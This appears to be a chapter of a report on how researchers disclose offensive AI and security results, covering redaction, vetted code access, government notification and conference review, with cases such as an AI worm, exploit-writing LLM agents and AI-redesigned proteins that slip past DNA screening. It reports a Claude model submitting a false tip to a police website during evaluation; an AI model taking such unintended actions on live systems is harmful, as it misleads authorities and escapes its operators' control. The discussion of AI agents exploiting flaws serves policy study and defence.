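The need for a warning justifies publishing the result, the conditions of the test and the defences that would have helped, but not the harness. It is harder to decide whether to publish other details, such as how the worm behaves on an infected machine. A company needs this information to detect the worm, but an attacker could use it to make a copy less conspicuous.

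## Withholding details and controlling access to code

Researchers who publish an attack result without everything behind it have to choose what to cut. These are the main options, from the smallest cut to the largest:

| Withheld part | What an attacker loses | What reviewers and defenders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the targets | A ready list of products to attack | Users of those products get no warning, and nobody can check whether the targets were typical |
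| Prompts (the written instructions to the model) | Some hours of trial and error | Reviewers can't tell how much help the model had |
| Harness design | The ideas that make a weak model effective | Reviewers can't see why the attack works, and defenders know less about what to look for |
| Code | A working tool | Outsiders can't rerun the experiment or test a defence against it |
| The method itself | Everything except the news that the attack is possible | Reviewers have to take the result on trust |

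The Toronto group withheld more than most, keeping back its worm's code, most of the harness design and the model's name. But the amount withheld is a poor guide to the protection it gives. Withholding a lot protects nobody if attackers can easily replace what is missing, and the only part they couldn't have worked out may be a small detail.

### The conflict with open science

Scientists publish their code partly so that other people can find their mistakes. In *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could break into 40 web applications with known critical flaws, and put their data and code online. Auditors later found a shortcut in one type of task. The agent was supposed to trick the application into contacting a forbidden server, but it could contact the server itself and still get credit (*CyberEvolver*, 2026). If the code had been private, the error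 would probably have gone unnoticed.

For its 2026 conference, USENIX told authors to make their artifacts (the code, data or models behind a paper) available when they submitted the paper, or to explain why they couldn't. One acceptable reason was to stop people from misusing an attack method "before defenses are deployed". That wording suits a flaw awaiting a patch, because the reason for secrecy ends once the patch is deployed. The 2027 call lists "adversarial risk" without mentioning future defences, so a paper demonstrating an offensive capability can use this exception even if no fix is expected.

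In 2026, reviewers had to accept the authors' justification for withholding code as dangerous. If they didn't, the authors had to share the artifacts or the paper would not be published. In its call for artifacts, USENIX gave zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about, as an example of material that might qualify for withholding. Authors still had to publish the parts that weren't sensitive. Under that rule, the Toronto group could have withheld the worm but not the test network, which it has promised to release anyway.

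For 2027, USENIX asks authors to share artifacts with reviewers "if at all possible", even those that will never be public. Only the committee members assigned to the paper may open them. This process is poorly suited to malware because authors must use a link that doesn't track visitors, which keeps both sides anonymous. A team that uploaded a worm wouldn't know who had downloaded it. Authors may withhold artifacts from reviewers when submission isn't possible, but USENIX's examples are non-disclosure agreements and legal constraints. A team that considered its code too dangerous for an anonymous link would have to argue separately for withholding it.

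### Checking a result while the code stays private

After USENIX accepts a paper, a separate artifact evaluation committee tests whether the code runs and reproduces the paper's results. At least two members look at each submission, and they must keep it confidential and retain no part of it afterwards. Authors can apply for the "Results Reproduced" badge even if the public will never see the artifact, so a paper about a worm could in principle earn one. The evaluators would need to run the worm in a sealed network, and the safest one available is probably the authors' own.

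A committee could also test such a system without seeing the code at all. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, measured how well AI agents break into web applications by hiding a fresh random string in each one. They counted a success only if the agent's output contained that string. Reviewers could borrow the idea:

1. They prepare several virtual machines with flaws of the kind described in the paper, and hide a random string on each.
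2. The authors run their system against these machines in their own sealed network, while a reviewer watches remotely.
3. The authors send back the strings the system found, and the reviewers compare them with their list.

This test would show that the system works on machines its authors had never seen, while revealing very little about how it works. A skilled person could break in by hand and credit the AI, so somebody has to watch. The system might also reach the string by an unintended route, as happened with CVE-Bench, so at least one reviewer should read the logs as well. Each of the Toronto group's main runs lasted a week, and few volunteer reviewers could supervise a test that long, although a shorter run on a handful of machines would catch an outright false claim.

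### The car immobiliser paper

The best-known fight over redaction at a security conference was about *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, in which Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2015) studied a chip that lets a car's engine start only when the right key is nearby. Many Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo models used the chip. They worked out its secret cipher and found three attacks, one of which recovered a key within 30 minutes and let them start the car.

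USENIX Security accepted the paper for 2013. That June, Volkswagen obtained an interim injunction from the High Court in London that stopped the researchers from publishing the paper's key sections. The judge thought Volkswagen or Thales, which had probably created the cipher, was likely to win a trial over confidential information. According to the summary in York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al*, he recognised the value of academic free speech but weighed it against "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars".

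Two of the companies had asked the researchers to remove a single definition, and the researchers had refused. The judge pointed out that a redacted paper could still report that they had derived the cipher and found an attack. The computer scientist Ed Felten criticised the injunction in *British Court Blocks Publication of Car Security Paper*, from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. When a reader made the same point as the judge, Felten replied that if removing the passage could prevent the harm, the passage must matter to readers too. The basic difficulty with redaction is that attackers and other scientists often most need the same sentence.

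Verdult and colleagues were still allowed to speak at the 2013 conference, but without presenting the paper's technical core. They also posted a hash of the blocked paper so they could later prove what they had written and when. The paper came out in 2015, after a settlement. According to press reports at the time, one sentence had been removed.

The two-year delay seems to have achieved little. Verdult and colleagues had extracted the cipher from software that came with a key-programming device already on sale, so a determined thief could have done the same. Local police had told them that some cars were disappearing in ways nobody could explain, and suspected thieves of using similar devices. Two years is also short compared with the life of a car. The paper included a remedy for one of the attacks, which owners could apply themselves by using a suitable radio reader to change a few bits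 in the chip's memory. The injunction covered the technical contents, so it probably delayed the remedy too.

### The agents that exploited known flaws

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, University of Illinois, April 2024) reported that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4 could exploit 13 of 15 publicly known flaws (87%) when given a description of each flaw and five attempts. With a single attempt, the rate was 40%. Without the descriptions, the agent exploited only one of the 15. Nine other models exploited none of the flaws.

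The group told OpenAI beforehand and, at the company's request, withheld the prompt but offered it to researchers who asked. The prompt was 1,056 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly two pages. The paper described the rest of the agent, which used publicly available software and took only 91 lines of code. An attacker who could write that code could presumably also write a two-page prompt, so withholding it probably offered little protection.

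The group did not publish its prompt, its code or a record of the agent's actions, and this hindered reviewers more than attackers. The security researcher Chris Rohlf looked up the 15 flaws and found public exploits for 11 of them, mostly a few lines long. Because the agent could also search the web, Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, suspected that it had fetched and adapted other people's exploits instead of devising its own. The unpublished materials would have helped considerably in checking this. The record of the agent's actions would have been the most useful to reviewers and possibly the least useful to a criminal, since the exploits were already public.

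Comparable systems then appeared in public, with progressively less held back:

| Date | Work | Published material |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Fang and colleagues | General design, without the prompt or code |
| March 2025 | Zhu and colleagues, including some of the same researchers | Data and code for testing agents on 40 critical flaws |
| February 2026 | *AXE*, a system that confirms whether reported flaws are exploitable | Prompts, records of runs and full implementation |
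| July 2026 | Dhakal and colleagues | Prompts, test software and a selection of redacted transcripts |

The entry for *AXE* (2026) is the most informative. *AXE* used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released only a month after the Illinois paper, and published everything, so full details were available for a model of about the same generation. Its agent had some inside information about each application, so the comparison is inexact. Even so, 22 months is a generous upper limit on the time that withholding the prompt could have gained.

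The first public successor, by Zhu and colleagues, also had far worse results. Its best agents exploited 13% of 40 flaws when given descriptions and five attempts, compared with 87% in the earlier paper. This suggests that the original 15 flaws were easy, but it doesn't prove Rohlf right, because the new flaws were all critical and the tasks differed. Scores on the new test then rose quickly. *CyberEvolver* lists results from 8% in March 2025 to 90% in February 2026, both without descriptions of the flaws, but cautions that the test conditions changed in between.

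### Proving a result without revealing the method

In March 2026, Google's quantum computing group found a more elegant way to withhold a method. It had designed unusually efficient circuits (sequences of operations for a quantum computer) for breaking elliptic curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and many other systems. No existing quantum computer could run the circuits, but owners of the affected systems needed to know how large a machine would have to be to run them, so that they could plan their move to safer cryptography.

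Google published the size and a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing people that a statement is true without revealing why. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that this let others check the company's estimates without learning the sensitive details. The cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software (2026) considered it a reasonable approach to a disclosure problem with "no good precedent".

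The Google software that produced the proof had bugs. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company used these bugs to create a valid-looking proof of an even better circuit that it didn't have. For about two weeks, an outsider could have used them to "prove" a false claim. Google has since repaired the code, and its scientific claims were unaffected.

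The circuits didn't stay secret for long either. Craig Gidney, one of the paper's authors, writes that "we didn't expect the proofs to survive the year". *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that other researchers had publicly reproduced and improved the circuits by 2 June. Gidney also observes that keeping one result secret means keeping related work secret, because that work can reveal the result.

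This method would be difficult to apply to an AI worm. A circuit is fixed, so software can check its size and output. A worm makes thousands of calls to a language model over several days, and a zero-knowledge proof of all that computation would be extremely expensive to produce. The proof also wouldn't show that the test network resembled a real one, which was the main doubt about the Toronto result. A reviewer with a few virtual machines and some hidden strings could learn more for less money.

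### Bird flu and designed proteins

Biologists have tried redaction on results with higher stakes. In 2011, groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The government was to find a way to give those details to scientists and health officials who needed them.

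It couldn't do so in time. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 preferred full publication after a delay, partly because they saw no practical way to decide quickly who should receive the missing parts. In March the board considered revised manuscripts and voted to change its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

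The board had other reasons too, including a clearer account of how dangerous the viruses were and how the findings might help surveillance. But without a distribution system, it had to choose between telling everyone and telling almost no one. Redaction was also late because Fouchier had already announced the result at a conference in September 2011.

In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues from Microsoft and several partner organisations published a paper in *Science* for which they had already set up the distribution system. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences, such as the gene for a toxin. The researchers found that AI design tools could rewrite dangerous proteins so that this software often missed them. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers on improvements, and the updated programs caught about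 97% of the designs judged most likely to work.

The paper describes the problem and the fix, while IBBIS, an independent biosecurity organisation based in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code in tiers according to how hazardous they are. Applicants say who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and biosecurity experts review the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement suited to the tier. The arrangement also allows material to be released if it stops being dangerous, and another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

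This is the closest model for an AI capability demonstration, because the researchers combined a partial fix with permanent controls on the rest. Their task was easier than the Toronto group's would be, because only a few screening programs needed repair and the researchers could contact the makers privately.

### How long redaction lasts

Withholding a detail protects people until someone rebuilds the missing part or a better model makes it unnecessary. The Illinois prompt was easy to rebuild, while the quantum circuits took specialists about two months. The Toronto harness falls somewhere between the two, and nobody outside the group knows enough about it to be more precise.

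Dhakal and colleagues measured the effect of better models directly. They ran Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose programming agent, with its normal instructions on 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications. It solved 67% of them on one pass with GPT-5, and 92% with the newer GPT-5.5. Adding instructions written for hacking didn't improve the GPT-5 score. Harnesses built for security work still gave some advantage over the plain agent with a comparable model, but a newer model could make up the difference.

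So withholding a prompt protects very little, and withholding a harness protects less each time the models improve. The harness probably matters more for a small model like the one in the Toronto worm. Guan and colleagues argue that such models can already make good enough decisions and mainly lack technical knowledge, which the group's harness supplied. If the next small models have more of that knowledge, attackers will need less from the harness, and the group's redactions may be much less useful in two years, even if they are very useful now.

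A team that withholds its code also can't stop others from publishing similar work. For *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan had agents write exploits for a previously unknown flaw in a JavaScript engine, then published all the code and raw data. Someone rebuilding a withheld harness can start from work like this.

Announcing a result may help attackers more than any detail, since the announcement encourages them to try and a published measurement gives them something to beat. The quick reproduction of Google's circuits fits this explanation, but it was done by experts, who needed only a hint. Criminals who can run other people's tools but can't design an agent gain little from hearing that something is possible, and there are many more of them than experts.

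Authors who worry about announcing a result can publish the measurements and leave out details that would point others toward a working method, such as which of several approaches to the harness succeeded.

### The argument for full disclosure

Many security researchers think it is a mistake to withhold details and control access to code. Rohlf argued that defenders should assume "bad actors are already in possession of similar tools", and that hiding information therefore only keeps it from the people who would use it for protection. Felten thought that blocking the Megamos paper would draw attention to the weakness while denying researchers the useful part, the explanation of what had gone wrong.

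Experience has more often than not supported those who doubt that redaction works. Anyone who bought the software could get the Megamos cipher, and the Illinois prompt was easy to replace. Redaction also made the Illinois paper's warning less convincing. Rohlf concluded from the missing evidence that the models of the time did not pose the danger the paper described and that it risked feeding a false alarm. Two years later, the two strongest models tested in *ExploitGym* produced working exploits for 157 and 120 of its flaws. The Illinois group had been right about where AI capability was heading, and a fuller record might have persuaded sceptics sooner.

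But the argument for publishing was developed for flaws that somebody could fix. Publishing the details of a flaw shows its vendor exactly what to repair and embarrasses the vendor into repairing it. Publishing a worm's harness puts no comparable pressure on anyone, and network owners can take the usual precautions without seeing the harness. Rohlf's assumption that attackers already have similar tools was also more plausible for a 91-line script than it is for a tool that took a research team months to build.

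This reply answers the case for publishing the code, but not Rohlf's complaint about evidence, which concerns whether a result is true. It does not justify withholding the code and the records from everyone.

### Who gets access, and who decides

Vetted-access arrangements so far differ mainly in who checks the requests. Fang and colleagues offered their prompt "upon request" and gave no criteria. For sensitive artifacts, USENIX recommends the restricted-access feature of public archives such as Zenodo, which stores the files permanently and lets authors control who can open them. The Toronto group planned for its university to run the process, while the protein researchers handed theirs to an outside body.

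Authors are the worst placed to decide who gets access to their code. They know the material best, but some applicants will want it to show that the paper is wrong, as Rohlf would have. A university is slightly less involved, but it has a reputation to protect and may have little experience vetting strangers from other countries. An independent body avoids both problems, but a typical research group can't afford one.

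AI companies vet researchers as well. The main experiments in *ExploitGym* relied on the companies' trusted-access programmes, in which approved researchers could use the models with their safeguards switched off. With the safeguards on, the results would have measured the safeguards as much as the models. This vetting also lets the companies choose who may publish on how dangerous their products are. Anthropic likewise limited Project Glasswing to organisations it selected.

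The obvious criteria for granting access are identity, employer, purpose and the ability to store the code safely. Each is reasonable, but together they favour people at large, well-known institutions and are likely to exclude independent researchers, students without a supervisor willing to sign, and small security companies. Researchers in countries under sanctions may be barred by law whatever their purpose. Hospitals and small firms, which a copied worm might hurt most, would rarely have anyone qualified to apply, so they would depend on security companies getting access and building the results into products.

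Giving more people access raises the risk of a leak. Suppose, as a hypothetical figure, that each person with a copy has a 1% chance per year of leaking it or having it stolen. With ten holders, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. With 50 holders, it is about 39%. A single leak is enough to defeat the restriction, because nobody can recall a file once it is online.

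Many applicants don't need a copy, however. A company that wants to know whether its product detects the worm could send the product to the holders of the code, who would test it against the worm in the sealed network and return the results. A researcher who doubts a success rate could ask for another run under different conditions. Recordings of the worm's network traffic would be enough for some defensive work. A cautious committee could offer this kind of access to applicants it would otherwise turn down, because it would only have to trust them with the results. The holders would have to do the work, though, and a university group can't promise to do that for long, because its students graduate and its grant runs out.

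## Telling governments before publication

A university group can't privately warn everyone who runs a network, and it may not last long enough to control access to dangerous code. A government can reach more people and will still exist in ten years, which is a good reason to tell it about an attack before publishing. The Toronto group did this with its worm, and Anthropic and OpenAI did it in 2026 after their models found weaknesses in the mathematics that protects internet traffic.

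### What a government can do with the notice

A vendor can repair its own product and tell its customers. A government that receives the same notice can do other things:

- Warn operators: officials can tell the people who run hospitals, power stations or military networks to take precautions, and can tell some of them more in confidence than they tell the public.
- Speed up migration: they can set dates after which government departments and suppliers must stop using a weak technology.
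- Coordinate across firms: they can get competitors to act on the same day.
- Confirm a finding: officials who have seen the details can vouch for them without revealing them.

Researchers also have to choose which part of the government to tell:

| Body | Example | What it can do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agency | CISA | Pass a warning to manufacturers and operators | Has little power over private companies |
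| Intelligence agency | The US National Security Agency (NSA) | Test the finding and share it secretly with allies | May want to use the flaw itself |
| Regulator | A banking supervisor | Order the firms it supervises to act | May penalise a firm that reports its own failings |
| Police | A city force | Investigate a crime | Can do little before there is one |

These roles overlap. The NSA breaks foreign codes and also protects American government networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises the public but is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, and Canada's equivalent is also part of a signals intelligence agency. A researcher may therefore be unable to warn only the defenders.

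### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

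The government had gone public first, on 2 December, when the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged owners of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and is meant to withstand quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance instructed these owners to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, backed the call the same day.

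A day later Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed that the discovery was "new" and "valid". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and that Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms. Google had used a cryptographic proof to vouch for its secret quantum circuits, whereas here the public has to trust an official. The British confirmation is independent only to the extent that British experts checked the mathematics themselves. Whitehouse did, however, assess the practical risk, which a proof cannot do. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and thought people need not worry about their bank accounts.

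The NSA wanted operators to speed up immediately, while the NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems must move by the end of 2030, and insisted that the dates were not optional. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) mentions that American national security systems already faced a deadline of 1 January, which may partly explain the difference.

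Telling governments early was useful because replacement encryption already existed. Whitehouse estimated that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. The findings therefore resembled an ordinary vulnerability more than the Toronto worm, although the repair is unusually slow. Migration also can't protect messages that adversaries have already recorded in the hope of decrypting them later, a practice the NSA mentioned in its notice.

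The companies also had to address the models' capability, because a model that found one weakness might help a customer find another. To prevent this, they are strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models, which nobody can do for an open-weight model.

### A warning that was hard to interpret

The announcement caused considerable confusion. On 30 November Anthropic had published unrelated research on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, so the public heard about two sets of findings within three days. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes a "messy and confusing disclosure process" in which people filled the gaps with increasingly dire speculation. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price. By 5 December a US official was assuring Caputo, Pantazi and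 Kay that bank accounts were not being drained and nobody needed to hoard food (*The world is not ending*, 2026).

NIST, which sets the civilian standards, might have settled some of this. On 3 December, NIST (2026) expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research "reported by Anthropic". Soghoian (2026), an independent security expert, points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this phrase appears to mean the published papers, not the secret findings that had caused the alarm. Soghoian also understands that the experts who know the details have been sworn to secrecy.

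The secrecy also didn't work very well. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a cryptography library, inferred a likely target from the algorithms the NSA guidance flagged. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his firm had been briefed, and he told people which two families of encryption to assume were affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Neither the government nor the AI companies have confirmed either account. But the problem is general, because operators need to know what to replace, and an attacker can use the same information to decide where to look.

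A government warning about an AI worm would be easier to write, because the usual network precautions apply whatever harness the worm uses. Officials could give operators complete instructions without revealing anything the Toronto group had redacted.

### When notice leads to control

By 6 December, reporting had shifted from the government's expected announcement to the restrictions it might impose. A Reuters story, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI cryptography research at the NSA's request. The sources said the agency was considering a "first look" at any significant findings, security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, and limits on what commercial users could do. Reuters could not establish whether these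 would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

Soghoian writes that the NSA has "already shut down" the companies' research, which goes further than the reported requests. The difference may matter little in practice if a company feels unable to refuse a request.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called codebreaking a "huge national security issue" and thought the government was right to decide who sees what and when. Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies could do the same research. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point in their joint statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

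The value of a pause depends on how soon somebody else would find the weaknesses. Two companies separately found some within a few months, which suggests that it may not take long. The evidence is imperfect because the companies have similar models and haven't said whether they found the same weakness. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and that, by some estimates, Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right and Chinese laboratories kept working, the pause has already used up about two-thirds of the lead.

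According to the other source, some non-American cryptographers might even have their own work classified so that they could no longer read it. This is a particular concern for university teams, whose members often work in different countries, as the Toronto team's do. If one government had classified the worm results, the team might have been unable to publish them or even discuss them with each other. Nothing suggests that Canada considered this, but researchers who plan to notify an intelligence agency should take legal advice first.

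### Police radios: an earlier and slower case

The TETRA:BURST case went more smoothly but took much longer. TETRA is a radio standard that police forces, emergency services and infrastructure operators use in many countries. Its encryption algorithms were secret until researchers at Midnight Blue, a small Dutch security firm, extracted them from a radio and found five vulnerabilities.

The worst flaw was in an encryption algorithm called TEA1. A hidden step reduced what appeared to be an 80-bit key to 32 bits. An attacker therefore had to try about 4 billion keys instead of about a trillion trillion, and an ordinary laptop could do that in around a minute.

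Midnight Blue reported the flaws to the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre in late 2021. The centre took on notifying manufacturers and other countries' national response teams, and agreeing a publication date. The researchers announced the flaws on 24 July 2023 and presented the technical details in August, at the Black Hat industry conference and at USENIX Security. The embargo lasted more than a year and a half, several times the usual 90 days.

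The long delay before publication was easier to justify than it would be for most software. Manufacturers could fix some of the flaws with new firmware, but no patch could restore the missing key bits in TEA1. Its users had to switch to another algorithm or add another layer of encryption, and police forces can't replace thousands of radios in a few weeks. A small firm would also have struggled to find every affected operator, let alone get a foreign police force to listen.

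The case also shows that a government can have mixed interests in getting a flaw fixed. The standard's custodians attributed the weak key to export controls, which had limited the strength of encryption that manufacturers could sell abroad. *Wired* reported at the time that documents leaked by Edward Snowden described British and American agencies intercepting TETRA traffic in other countries. Some governments that most needed the warning may therefore have had allies that preferred the flaw to remain.

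TETRA:BURST is still the best model for disclosure when defence is slow and expensive, because the researchers left notification to a coordinating agency and kept to an agreed publication date. Without that date, operators who were not ready could have kept asking for more time.

### The Toronto worm and the false police tip

Guan and colleagues gave the Canadian government their results but kept the worm's code and experimental data within the research team. This avoided giving a working weapon to a government that might want one. They also invited other governments to contact them, but officials there first had to notice the paper.

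The Canadian bodies do not seem to have commented publicly on the worm. On 22 June, 20 days after the paper came out, the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) issued a general warning about attacks using the most advanced AI. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes their statement that "the timeline is not years, it is months". The agencies told boards to make sure their defences worked under pressure. The Toronto group's briefing may have contributed to the warning, but the timing alone is poor evidence of this because the agencies had many other reasons for concern that summer.

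In the remaining case, an experiment affected the authorities themselves. Anthropic reported on 9 October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In July, one model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

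They had a good point, because keeping quiet about a false tip protects nobody, unlike an embargo on a vulnerability. If an officer had taken the tip seriously, only the police could have removed it from an investigation. Part of the delay came from failing to notice the tip, so a rule requiring prompt notification would not have been enough. Teams that let agents use the live internet also need to read the logs soon after each run. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

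| Case | Body informed | Timing | Withheld from the public | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TETRA:BURST | Dutch cybersecurity centre | Over a year and a half before publication | Everything until July 2023 | Patches, and a change of encryption for some users |
| Toronto worm | Several Canadian bodies | Before the preprint, on unpublished dates | Code, model name and most of the harness | No known public response |
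| Cryptography findings | US government, which told Britain | Before 2 December 2026, on unpublished dates | Algorithms and methods | Faster migration, rumours and a pause in research |
| False police tip | Philadelphia police | About two months after the event | Not a reason for the delay | A complaint, and new limits on evaluations |

### Agencies that keep flaws for themselves

WannaCry is the standard example of the risk of trusting an intelligence agency with a software flaw. The ransomware spread using an exploit that the NSA had developed and reportedly used for years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. The NSA alerted Microsoft only after somebody had stolen the exploit. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, the thieves published the exploit in April, and WannaCry struck in May.

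The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. Several agencies weigh the flaw's intelligence value against the danger of leaving it unpatched. Outsiders usually can't check the result. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses the AI companies reported, and concedes that only people with access to classified information could answer.

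An intelligence agency has less to gain from hiding the existence of an AI worm, because anyone with a suitable open-weight model might build one. But it could still want the harness for its own operations. Researchers can reduce this risk by sharing results without code, as the Toronto group did, or by telling a civilian agency at the same time.

### Countries that hear nothing

Telling only one government can leave others guessing. On 30 November, two days before the American announcement, Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, was examining a rumour that somebody had cracked RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption. The rumour had spread partly because Elon Musk repeated it, according to The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026). By 3 December the BSI was urging companies and public authorities to adopt better encryption,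 according to Deutschlandfunk's *BSI und US-Behörden raten wegen KI zu besserer Verschlüsselung* (2026).

Germany may still have been informed, since an agency with a confidential briefing might also have responded cautiously to a rumour. But most countries have no classified channel to the Americans like the one the British had, even though their hospitals use the same software and encryption. A university team that wants to treat these countries fairly could ask a coordinating agency to warn national response teams everywhere, as the Dutch centre did for TETRA.

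### Funders and approval

A government body may also have helped pay for the research. The Toronto group has not named the bodies it informed, so outsiders can't tell whether they included its grant partner, Defence Research and Development Canada. Telling that agency would not have been improper. A funder is likely to understand the work, but it has an interest in the project looking worthwhile, so its reaction is weak evidence that publication is safe.

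USENIX removes funding acknowledgements from submissions to keep authors anonymous, and requires them only in the final version. Reviewers who read that the authors "informed the government" would therefore not know whether that government had funded the project. Program chairs could ask the authors privately.

The same rules stop reviewers from giving notice themselves. Committee members must keep submissions confidential, and the only stated reason for sharing one outside the committee is to let other conferences check for duplicates. If a reviewer receives an alarming paper about a worm and its authors have told nobody, the reviewer has to go through the chairs to persuade them to give notice. USENIX lets authors disclose vulnerabilities to vendors or the public during review, so anonymity doesn't justify waiting.

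Notifying a government can also look like getting its permission. An official who attends a briefing and raises no objection may have lacked the time, expertise or legal power to object. The Minnesota researchers had a formal ruling from their university's board, and their Linux experiment was still indefensible. A committee learns very little from an ethics statement that only lists the agencies informed. It would learn more from knowing what the authors showed officials, what the officials asked for, and whether the authors changed anything as a result. Guan and colleagues don't say which of their publication choices changed after they talked to officials.

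### What the law requires

Most reporting laws concern flaws in products. China's rules on network product vulnerabilities, in force since September 2021, require manufacturers to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. Independent researchers may report to the ministry but generally don't have to. They must not publish before a fix is available unless the authorities have assessed the case. They also must not disclose an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation or individual except the product's maker. On a plain reading, this would stop a researcher in China from submitting a paper about an unpatched flaw to reviewers abroad.

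China's industry ministry enforces its rules on reporting software flaws. In December 2021 it suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud after one of the company's engineers reported a severe flaw in the logging software Log4j to the American foundation that maintains it before the ministry heard about it. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, later found that the ministry shares reported flaws with bodies connected to Chinese intelligence. A duty to report flaws to a government can therefore give attackers, as well as defenders, information they can use.

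The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has a narrower trigger. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report a vulnerability in their products if they learn that attackers are actively exploiting it. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The duty doesn't cover a flaw that a researcher has only demonstrated in a laboratory, and it doesn't apply to the researcher in any case.

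Neither law requires anyone to report a capability as such, but each has a provision that might be relevant. The Chinese rules prohibit publishing programs made specially for exploiting vulnerabilities to harm networks, which might cover a worm's code. The European act lets anyone voluntarily report a "cyber threat" that could affect the risk to a product, even if there is no particular flaw. A European university with an AI worm could use that provision to report it to a coordinating agency.

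Laws on AI developers come closer to requiring that governments be told before publication. In 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to give the US government the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. The order explicitly covered automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California now requires large developers to send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include offensive cyber capabilities.

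All of these duties fall on companies that train very large models. The Toronto group trained no models, so the duties don't cover its kind of research. Telling a government about such a capability is still mostly voluntary for a university team, unless a grant or contract requires it.

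## How AI conferences handle research that could help attackers

If a team doesn't tell a government about its work, a conference's reviewers may be the first outsiders to ask about misuse. Research on AI agents is often submitted to an AI conference instead of a security one. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the leading conferences on machine learning. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main conferences on language technology, most of which share a reviewing service called ACL Rolling Review.

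### Ethics review at NeurIPS

NeurIPS uses a procedure similar to that of the security conferences. Reviewers, and the area chairs who supervise them, can flag a paper that may violate the conference's code of ethics. Volunteer ethics reviewers then describe the risks and recommend changes, and the authors can reply. In its call for these volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) asked each to take up to five papers during two weeks in July or an emergency period that ended on 13 August.

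Under the NeurIPS handbook (2026), only the program chairs, not the ethics reviewers, can reject a paper on ethical grounds. They may do so in extreme cases, whatever the paper's scientific quality. When the conference has rejected papers for gross violations, it has given the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. The same approach would suit a paper that gives too much detail about an attack.

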